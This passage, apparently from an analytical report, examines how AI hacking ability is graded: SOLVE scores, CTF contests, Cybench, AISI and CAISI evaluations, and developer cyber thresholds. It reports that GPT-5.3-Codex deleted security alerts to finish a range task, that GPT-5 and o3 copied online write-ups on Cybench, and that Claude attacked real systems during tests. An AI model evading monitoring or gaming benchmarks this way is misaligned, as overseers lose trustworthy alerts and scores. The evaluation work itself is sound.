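Here c₁ to cₙ are the scores of the n components. A component with a score of zero adds 1 to the sum, and the last term removes these 1s. A task with one component at 6.5 and the rest at zero scores 6.5, which is medium. A second component at 6.5 raises the task's score to 7.2, which is hard.

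Each grade covers a range of this score. Irregular describes who could solve a task in each range, and Anthropic added rough estimates of how long one person working alone would take.

| Score | Grade | Irregular's description | Anthropic's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | Newcomer to security research | Under 1.5 hours |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | Experienced security researcher | 1.5–4 hours |
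| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | Expert security researcher | Much more than 4 hours |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Needs top security research skills | None |

On the SOLVE scale, an expert can solve a "hard" task, and "expert" tasks are harder still. Irregular says on its evaluation platform that expert tasks are designed to challenge even top professionals with specialist knowledge. UK AISI's expert tier requires ten years of experience, which is probably a lower bar. Google DeepMind also explains its grades differently. It compares its hard tasks, which Pattern Labs helped develop, to the level of an experienced professional, which would be medium on SOLVE.

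Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a contest run by Australian university societies in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The SOLVE score had an R² of 0.83 with the number of teams that solved a challenge and 0.72 with the first solve time (both on logarithmic scales). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. The two contest measures had an R² of 0.88 with each other, so Irregular did not expect any score to do better.

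This is fairly good evidence that SOLVE puts tasks in the right order, although Irregular chose the 16 challenges itself. The comparison provides no evidence for the skill labels in the table, because it used teams' results and not their members' experience. Irregular writes that extensive comparison with people of different expertise is still needed. It also acknowledges that two experts may score the same task differently, and that a task's difficulty may differ for humans and models.

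The published version of SOLVE does not cover reverse engineering or simulated network attacks, but the Claude 4 suite includes 8 reverse-engineering and 4 network tasks, all graded. Anthropic does not explain how they were graded. When Irregular scored reverse-engineering tasks in its own check, it set vulnerability discovery to zero, which sometimes gave unexpected results.

### From a score of nine to "expert-level"

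Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported pass@1 on 23 private tasks developed with Irregular. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on the medium and hard tasks, but Anthropic still found "near-zero performance on Expert-level tasks", meaning those with a SOLVE score of at least 9.

In the same card, Anthropic graded Cybench tasks by first solve time, meaning how long the fastest team took. Tasks solved in less than 21 minutes were easy, and those that took more than an hour and a half were hard. In May, an hour and a half had been the upper limit for an easy task, but that limit was for one person working alone. "Hard" therefore has two meanings in the card, one based on contest solve times and the other on a judge's answers to a set of questions.

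Irregular's own summary, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, reports that the model struggled with tasks "requiring expert-level cybersecurity skills" and failed most hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a "moderately skilled" attacker. This conclusion moves from the difficulty of tasks to the skill of attackers, but no moderately skilled person took part in the tests. Irregular also saw the model list several possible solutions, some of them correct, and then try none of them. A human operator could have picked one and told the model to go ahead, so the model's failures when working alone may understate the help it could give.

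Other results support the conclusion better than the grades do. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and in five of those networks neither it nor any earlier Claude model obtained any critical assets. Outside specialists who tried to use the model for attacks also judged that it could not run mostly autonomous or advanced operations.

### Claude against human teams

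Live contests seem to test a label more directly, because people and the model attempt the same tasks at the same time. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025.

| Contest | Opponents | Claude's place | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate defence qualifier, February | College teams | 10th of 28 | – |
| picoCTF, March | Mostly pupils and students | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
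| Hack the Box AI vs Human, March | Human enthusiasts, 7 other AI teams | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| Collegiate defence regional, March | Qualified college teams | 6th of 9 | – |
| PlaidCTF, April | Open, with many strong teams | – | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Open, with many strong teams | – | 0 |
| Airbnb, June | Invited technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

The two collegiate contests belong to the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams keep a network running while the organisers' hackers attack it. They come closest to comparing Claude with undergraduates, and it finished around the middle. But Anthropic's statement in March was about CTF tasks, which mainly test attack. Claude also had advantages over the human teams. In the qualifier the attackers targeted it less aggressively, and in the regional final it did not have to protect physical devices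 such as security cameras. A fairer test of the "undergraduate" claim would be an attack contest open only to students, such as the CSAW final.

Claude placed in the top 3% of teams in picoCTF, which is less impressive than it sounds because more than a third of the teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Claude was in the top 5%. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that Claude was outperforming "nearly all" its human competitors in basic hacking contests. That fits picoCTF, but about a fifth of the teams finished ahead of Claude in the Hack the Box and Airbnb contests.

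Speed also affects the ranks. In the Hack the Box contest, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house. Anthropic calculated that with the same skill and a punctual start, Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th overall, and first instead of fourth among the AI teams. Measured from its actual start, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for roughly the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, as members of a human team can, but a company can add copies far more easily than a team can find members.

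At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th. If the contest had ended after an hour, Claude would have looked like one of the best teams from the technology industry. The final rank better reflects how it did on the harder challenges, though its early lead shows how quickly a model can solve easier ones.

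A researcher worked with Claude by hand for part of the picoCTF contest, so the result there includes human help. At Hack the Box, Claude read the files and submitted the flags without help.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, weeks after Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a third of Cybench. People call both sets of tasks professional-level, so no one could have predicted the difference from that label alone. But most of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's score was no lower than a typical entrant's.

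Sometimes Claude failed for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill. One server in the regional defence contest played an aquarium animation made of text characters whenever someone logged on. The animation filled Claude's context window, the automatic summary dropped the original goal, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log on.

### Cybench reaches 100%

Anthropic's Cybench results rose quickly, while its way of scoring them became stricter.

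| Model | Tasks used | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | pass@5 | About a third |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | pass@30 | 56% each |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | pass@10 | 76.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 35 | pass@1 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | pass@1 | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | pass@1 | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | pass@1 | 100% |

The 76.5% comes from an Anthropic post on Sonnet 4.5, and the last four scores come from *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card. In May 2025, a model given 30 attempts at each task failed 17 of 39. A year later, Mythos Preview solved every task on every attempt. The number of tasks fell because Anthropic could not run some of them on its systems. If the missing tasks are unusually hard, the 100% is slightly too high.

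Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench. Opus 4.6 had already reached the same score, so the benchmark could no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview did get further than Opus 4.6 through the attack in The Last Ones, UK AISI's cyber range.

### Tests defined by their targets

Anthropic had already added a different kind of test, CyberGym, in the Sonnet 4.5 card. It has no skill grades. The model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a known flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program. Anthropic describes the test conditions by cost, usually at most $2 per attempt. Sonnet 4 scored higher than in the original CyberGym paper, which Anthropic attributes partly to a better scaffold and looser token limits.

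CyberGym also counts crashes in the repaired version of the program, which mean that the model has found a different flaw. With 30 attempts per task, newer Claude models scored lower on this count. Anthropic attributes this to the models becoming better at finding the flaw they were asked for. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 listed CyberGym among its general capability tests and kept the suite of web, cryptography and other CTF tasks in its risk evaluations.

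Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which hid that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. UK AISI's expert-level tasks did not show this gap either, since GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on them than Mythos Preview. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where scores were not yet near the maximum, did show it.

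Anthropic's more recent reports compare a model with other models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest generally available model at the time. According to *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, the Opus 5 card contains five cyber capability evaluations, one of which apparently involves version 147 of the Firefox browser. Such a test is defined by a named program that readers can look up, and it doesn't require estimating who else could have done it.

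Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the public form, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing some cybersecurity tasks. Skill labels do not capture this difference, so a hacking score for the underlying model may overstate what an ordinary user can get from it.

Irregular has kept its human scale but now uses it, in SOLVE+, to score whole operations, including gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people and planning. It scored an exercise that imitates the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest single step scored 3.4, which is easy, and the whole operation scored 5.4, which is medium and within reach of an experienced researcher. Irregular recommends reading the scores for each step alongside the total.

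CTF tasks remain in use, and in 2026 some of them led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude, while working on such a task, attacked real systems on the internet. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner. onyxdigital lists the methods Anthropic reported: weak passwords, services that required no login, an exposed debug page and SQL injection. Anthropic said that Claude had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. Most of the methods that got Claude into these organisations would probably count as easy on Irregular's scale.

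## One model under three schemes: OpenAI o1 in December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI, US AISI and UK AISI published hacking scores for o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December as the successor to o1-preview. OpenAI used its contest tiers, UK AISI used its scale of professional experience, and US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 contest tasks. The two institutes published their results in a joint technical report. All percentages in the table are shares of tasks that o1 solved at least once.

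| Tester | Tasks | Attempts per task | Solved by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-school | 12 | 46% |
| OpenAI | Collegiate | 12 | 13% |
| OpenAI | Professional | 12 | 13% |
| US AISI | Cybench, "professional-level" contests | 10 | 45% |
| UK AISI | Technical non-expert | 10 | 79% |
| UK AISI | Apprentice | 10 | 36% or 46% |

o1 solved about the same share of US AISI's "professional-level" tasks as of OpenAI's high-school tasks. Its success rate on OpenAI's professional tasks was less than a third as high.

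### Thirteen apprentice tasks

The apprentice row has two values because the institutes published conflicting figures for o1. The opening summary of the technical report gives o1 46%, the same as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results section and the short public version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give o1 36% and Sonnet 46%.

The tier had 13 tasks, one fewer than in the November test of Sonnet, and the institutes do not explain the change. Six tasks out of 13 make 46%, five make 38% and four make 31%, so o1's reported 36% does not match any whole number of tasks. o1 also scored 36% on the apprentice-level tasks in one area, finding vulnerabilities, and someone may have copied the figure from there. The true score was probably five or six tasks. That puts o1 level with Sonnet or one task behind, a gap too small to matter, but the public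 summary shows o1 ten points behind.

The non-expert figures are easier to reconcile. If the tier still had 29 tasks, o1 solved 23 and Sonnet 26. Part of Sonnet's lead comes from a single successful attempt, since it solved "my first pwnie" in one attempt out of ten and o1 in none.

### What "professional-level" covers in Cybench

A team at Stanford University built the set from tasks in four contests held between 2022 and 2024: Hack the Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) calls these contests professional-level to distinguish them from picoCTF and CSAW, which earlier researchers had used for high-school and university tasks. "Professional" therefore describes the contests, as it did in OpenAI's first tiers.

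The team recorded a first solve time for each of the 40 tasks but did not grade them by skill. The table groups the tasks by that time and shows how many o1 solved within ten attempts. The counts come from the institutes' results for each task.

| First solve time | Tasks | Solved by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 7 |
| 78 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | 16 | 0 |

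Nine of the tasks took the first team less than ten minutes, and five took more than five hours. The "professional-level" label doesn't distinguish the tasks o1 always solved from the ones it never solved.

The score on a professional-level test therefore depends on the mix of tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved two of the 19 tasks with a first solve time of more than an hour, or 11%, which is close to its 13% on OpenAI's professional tier. It solved all 11 of the quickest tasks. Without solve times for OpenAI's professional tasks, it is impossible to check whether they resemble the slower part of Cybench.

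Professional-level tasks are not always harder than university-level ones. Zhang and colleagues judged RPGO, a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes, comparable to a CSAW task in the top difficulty grade of a university-level set. Eighteen of the 40 Cybench tasks have shorter first solve times than RPGO.

### Solve times from different contests

First solve times are more informative than the label, but they can't all be compared on one scale. US AISI defines the figure as the contest time that passed before any team solved the task, which may differ from the time a team spent working on it. An easy task could have a long first solve time if the strong teams started with other tasks. The time also depends on how many teams entered and how good they were, and on the differences between contests that US AISI had pointed out in November.

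A 50-minute task from one contest may therefore be easier than a 30-minute task from another. o1 solved Delulu, a 75-minute task, in all ten attempts but failed every attempt at SLCG, a 29-minute task. Differences between contests could explain part of this, though Delulu tests binary exploitation and SLCG tests cryptography.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem. In one of their tests, the model received a series of questions that led it through each task. With this help, GPT-4o solved a 52-minute task, whereas the longest it had solved unaided was an 11-minute task. They noted that a direct comparison was difficult because the longer task came from HKCert.

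Across the whole set, the times still predict fairly well what a model can do. o1 was more likely to solve tasks with short times, and more likely to solve them on every attempt. But it failed six of the 24 tasks that take people up to 75 minutes, so it would be too generous to say that it can solve tasks of that length.

### Why the three scores differ

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the tasks. Other differences between the tests matter too. Two groups ran the same models on Cybench, which shows how much.

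o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in the Stanford test, while US AISI reported a 26% success rate per attempt. The Stanford agent had one attempt at each task and at most 15 rounds, and it could see only its instructions and the last three rounds of its work. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt, gave the model more tools, including the program analyser Ghidra, and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. Both percentages are per-attempt success rates, so the difference comes mostly from the scaffold, the limits and the bug fixes.

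The message limit may have lowered o1's score more than other models' scores. In US AISI and UK AISI's November test, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point. The other models in the December test also gained little from later messages, while o1 kept solving more tasks as it approached the limit. It might have scored higher than 45% with 200 messages.

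Repeated attempts explain much less. OpenAI and the institutes used similar numbers of attempts, 12 and ten, and o1 was consistent on Cybench. Of the 18 tasks it solved at least once, it solved 13 in all ten attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%, only ten percentage points below its pass@10.

The institutes also tested a pre-release version of o1, which may not have been the version OpenAI scored. It had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In a CTF test, a badly formatted command can waste a message or end an attempt even if the model's idea was right. The institutes changed their instructions and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set again. They thought a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and made no claims about other versions.

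These differences are large enough to change which model scores higher. On OpenAI's tests, o1 scored lower than o1-preview in all three tiers, including 13% against 25% on the collegiate tasks. But when US AISI tested the models on Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks and o1-preview solved 14.

The comparison with the upgraded Sonnet also depends on the tester. o1 solved 18 Cybench tasks to Sonnet's 14, but did worse on UK AISI's non-expert tasks. Cryptography probably explains much of this difference. Fifteen of the 40 Cybench tasks are cryptographic, including the three that o1 solved and no other model did. UK AISI included some cryptographic tasks, but its suite focuses on vulnerability discovery and exploitation, networks, and operating systems.

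### What one label would have told a reader

Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that o1 was a weak hacker, because it failed more than half of the tasks meant for school pupils. It scored the same on the two upper tiers, so they could not have told from those scores whether its skill was closer to a student's or a professional's.

If the same reader had seen only "45% of professional-level tasks", they might have thought o1 could do nearly half of a professional's work. US AISI avoided this in the public summary, which calls Cybench "40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges" and leaves out the word "professional", though the technical report keeps it.

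UK AISI's result gives the most sensible picture of the three. It suggests that o1 can do most of what a software engineer with no security training could do and some of what a junior security worker could. This roughly fits the Cybench results, where o1 solved all the quick tasks, about half of the medium-length ones and none of the long ones. But the UK labels are only reviewers' predictions, and they would mislead a reader who took "apprentice" to cover the whole job, since o1 solved no apprentice-level tasks in network operations or in planning and carrying out attacks.

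None of the three scores measures how much a model can help a human attacker. UK AISI's testers found that o1-preview could warn a user when a technique might set off security alerts and suggest ways to avoid them, and they expected o1 to do the same. That advice might be more useful to someone trying to break into a company than the model's ability to solve one more test puzzle.

### The specialists who read the transcripts

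US AISI considered expert judgment as well as the percentages. Its hacking experts read transcripts of the models' attempts, together with specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were and how each model's strengths and weaknesses might carry over to real work.

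Such opinions could have tested the "professional-level" label, because the specialists presumably knew how the tasks compare with professional hackers' work. US AISI and UK AISI did not publish them. The technical report describes what the specialists were asked about, but not how many there were or whether they agreed. The institutes do call first solve times a "noisy" stand-in for how hard tasks are for humans.

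### How the US institute has described hacking ability since

CAISI, which replaced US AISI in 2025, has mostly described hacking ability by comparing models with one another. This suits its later work, much of which measures Chinese models against American ones. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced the first of these evaluations by reporting that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lag behind US models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

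In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. CAISI still used Cybench but did not give solve times or use the word "professional". Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 46.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4. These scores show which model is ahead but not how hard the tasks are for people.

By then first solve times, which were set by human teams in live contests with no write-ups to copy, had also become a less reliable guide to what the models were doing. CAISI analysed Cybench transcripts and identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. In one case GPT-5 downloaded a published write-up and submitted the flag from it.

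For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI replaced Cybench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult challenges from a training platform developed by Arizona State University. It limited each attempt to a weighted total of one million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 32%. CAISI estimated the DeepSeek figure from a subset of the tasks.

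CAISI combined these scores with results in software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, using a method based on item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for exams, to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the models are the students. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

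θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI converts ability into points, with 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 76% chance.

This method rates a task as difficult if models fail it, so the score requires no guess about the experience a person would need, but it also gives no information about people. CAISI instead translates the result into time. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier because the model performs about as well as GPT-5 did. That figure covers all five fields, not just hacking. It also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked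 about as good as US models released only two months earlier. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

Later in 2026 CAISI added ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It charted results on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, labeling the axis "success rate". It also used ExploitBench in its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The US models gained full control of the target, so that they could run any code they chose, in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions would help an attacker less than these scores suggest.

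## Attackers' skill levels in the developers' safety thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set cyber thresholds, the levels of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards. These thresholds do not specify an actor tier, meaning how skilled an attacker the company is worried about. They also leave out task labels such as "professional" and "hard", so no test score crosses a threshold by definition. The companies have to make the case that a model's scores show it has crossed one.

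### Who the attacker is

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber levels, High and Critical. In OpenAI's February 2026 wording, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI repeated both criteria unchanged in September 2026.

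OpenAI's thresholds outside cybersecurity do refer to people's skill levels. In biology, a High model helps novices create known threats, and a Critical model may help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In AI research, a High model is equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, has one cyber level. A model reaches this level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not specify who receives the uplift, although its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors". The framework mentions state groups only as possible thieves of the model. None of the tracked levels added in version 3.1 covers hacking.

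In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which sets out its members' thresholds side by side. Anthropic's threshold concerns the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large network intrusions that are hard to detect. The table summarises these thresholds and some of those from other members.

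| Developer | Level | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Not specified | Cyber operations scale up through automation |
| OpenAI | Critical | None needed | Zero-day exploits or new attacks against hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift 1 | Not specified | More expected harm, at severe scale |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Not specified | Sophisticated destructive attacks |
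| Meta | Cyber 1 | None needed | Automated break-in to a well-protected company network |
| Amazon | Cyber threshold | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level understanding | New high-value flaws found and exploited automatically |
| Microsoft | High | Low-to-medium skilled | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well resourced | Major flaws exploited, or new strategies against hardened targets |

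The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus on two dangers, that a model could help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and that a model could attack on its own. It writes that almost all the thresholds focus on uplift, meaning the help a model gives to human attackers, and that most of the concern is with low-skilled attackers. But in its table, only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill level. The Forum adds that nobody has settled how much help counts as "significant".

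Anthropic used "undergraduate" in 2025 to describe how well Claude did in hacking exercises, while Amazon uses it to describe what the attacker in its safety threshold already knows. A model that only matched that attacker might add little to their skill, though it could save them time.

The developers' thresholds give little attention to state groups as users of the models. UK AISI's 2024 scale had two levels for nation states, and the closest equivalent among the thresholds is Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert actor". According to the Forum, state groups may gain less from a model but could do the most harm.

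### GPT-5.3-Codex: High because OpenAI could not rule it out

OpenAI based its February 2026 decision on a study of past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. It found that each attack had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI tested the first skill with professional CTF tasks, the second with the cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench. It set a minimum score for each test, called a "canary threshold", but did not include these scores in the system card.

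If every High model would pass all three tests, failing one shows that a model is not High, but passing all three does not show that a model is High. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The professional tier was therefore one of three tests that could each rule out a High rating, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on it than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not classed as High. OpenAI says the older model lacked the necessary "operational consistency" but does not identify the test that showed this. If it was CVE-Bench, the margin was small. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the published scores of 87% and 90% correspond to 89 and 92 successes in 102 attempts. The models differed much more on the range, but its scoring is too lenient to measure consistency well.

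Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI acknowledged that its own cyber range did not represent a hardened target, and half of the High definition concerns such targets.

The attempts on the range also showed abilities that a CTF score would miss. In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and took the flag. OpenAI had not intended this route, though a real intruder might try much the same thing. After OpenAI closed the route, the model failed the scenario.

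### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High without concluding that it met that threshold.

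The published case did not include professional CTF tasks. OpenAI had already retired that set and CVE-Bench as saturated, and much of the new evidence came from real software.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the benchmark's Chrome flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

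OpenAI's expert-led tests matched the wording of the threshold most closely. Its specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

- **Browser:** After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but on a version that lacked some of the protections users would have. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.
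- **Operating system:** Within 12 hours Astra found several unknown flaws and a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results fit "without human intervention" well. They fit "many hardened real-world critical systems" less well, because OpenAI describes only two targets. OpenAI's two accounts of the attack on the operating system also differ. The model combined several flaws into one attack according to *Path to Astra*, but used a single flaw according to the system card.

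The outside evidence is mixed. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while Sol solved 34. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the predicted grades did not match the order of difficulty for this model. Astra solved none of the seven "elite" challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target.

This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI, which tested different targets and may set a lower bar for "hardened". The decision depends more on how that word is defined than on any skill label. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers agree only to a limited extent on what good security practice means.

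### Gemini 3 Pro: over the alert, under the threshold

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model's score on tasks graded as hard had set off the company's alert, but it failed all 13 simulated attacks, which were more realistic tests, so the company concluded that the model was below the critical level.

Version 3.1 of the framework describes a similar procedure. After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold.

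OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI treats a model as High if it passes every test that could have ruled out that level, even if its other results are poor. Google DeepMind, at least with Gemini 3 Pro, treated failure on whole attacks as enough to conclude that the model had not reached the level. By that reasoning, GPT-5.3-Codex might have stayed below the threshold because it failed every CyScenarioBench challenge.

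The 13 failures are weaker evidence about the threshold than they look, because the threshold concerns uplift. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a risk model based on how far AI could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. A model that cannot finish an attack alone could still save days of work for someone who can. Google's experts had already estimated what each stage of several past attacks would cost without AI. Google could measure the reduction directly by repeating those estimates, or timing the same work, with Gemini available.

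### Solving an expert's task and helping a novice

Uplift is a difference between two success rates for the same kind of person:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A model's score when it works alone does not measure how much it helps an attacker. Suppose a model alone solves 70% of a set of expert-level tasks. A novice who can solve none of them, but can set the model running correctly every time, raises their success rate by 70 percentage points. If the novice gets the setup wrong half the time, the gain is 35 points. An expert who already solves 80% can gain at most 20 points, though the model may save them many hours.

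A model's solo score can also understate how much it helps people. A model that solves nothing alone may still write the part of an exploit that an expert finds tedious, or explain an error message that would have stopped a beginner.

The gap narrows as models need less direction. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra received little more than a goal and some tools, and a novice could in principle provide a goal too. Tests of a model working alone are direct evidence for a threshold like Critical, which is about what the model does without people, but indirect evidence for Google DeepMind's or Amazon's threshold.

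A novice would also have to get past the safeguards. Astra's published hacking scores were achieved with access that ordinary users do not have, and *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Sol refused 59%. The public version could therefore help novices much less than the solo results suggest, unless attackers find a reliable way around the refusals.

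### Trials with people

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an early cyber uplift trial by Meta. The company recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff and divided them by offensive security experience into 31 "experts" and 31 "novices". Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet to help, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Meta found no significant gain in the number of attack stages they completed.

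The result is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of 2026. All participants worked without the model first, so the study could not separate any benefit of practice from the benefit of the model. With 31 people in a group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. A "novice" who works at a technology company is also closer to UK AISI's "technical non-expert" than to a member of the public.

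Comparing a model with professionals is a different kind of assessment. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that third-party testing found the model's ability to carry out whole attacks "below the level of a human professional". Such a claim is best supported when professionals and models attempt the same tasks.

Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues (2025) ran such a contest for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester.

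Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. The label "better than most professionals" would therefore have fit one agent but not others. Much of the difference between agents came from the scaffold. The AI agents also raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

Ten people are too few to represent a profession, and the ranking depends on how the team scored the findings. But this trial supports a comparison with humans better than any task label can, because its baseline is what professionals did on the same network. None of the ten worked with ARTEMIS, so the trial doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much the tool would have helped the weakest of them or a novice.

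### Early warning or substitute

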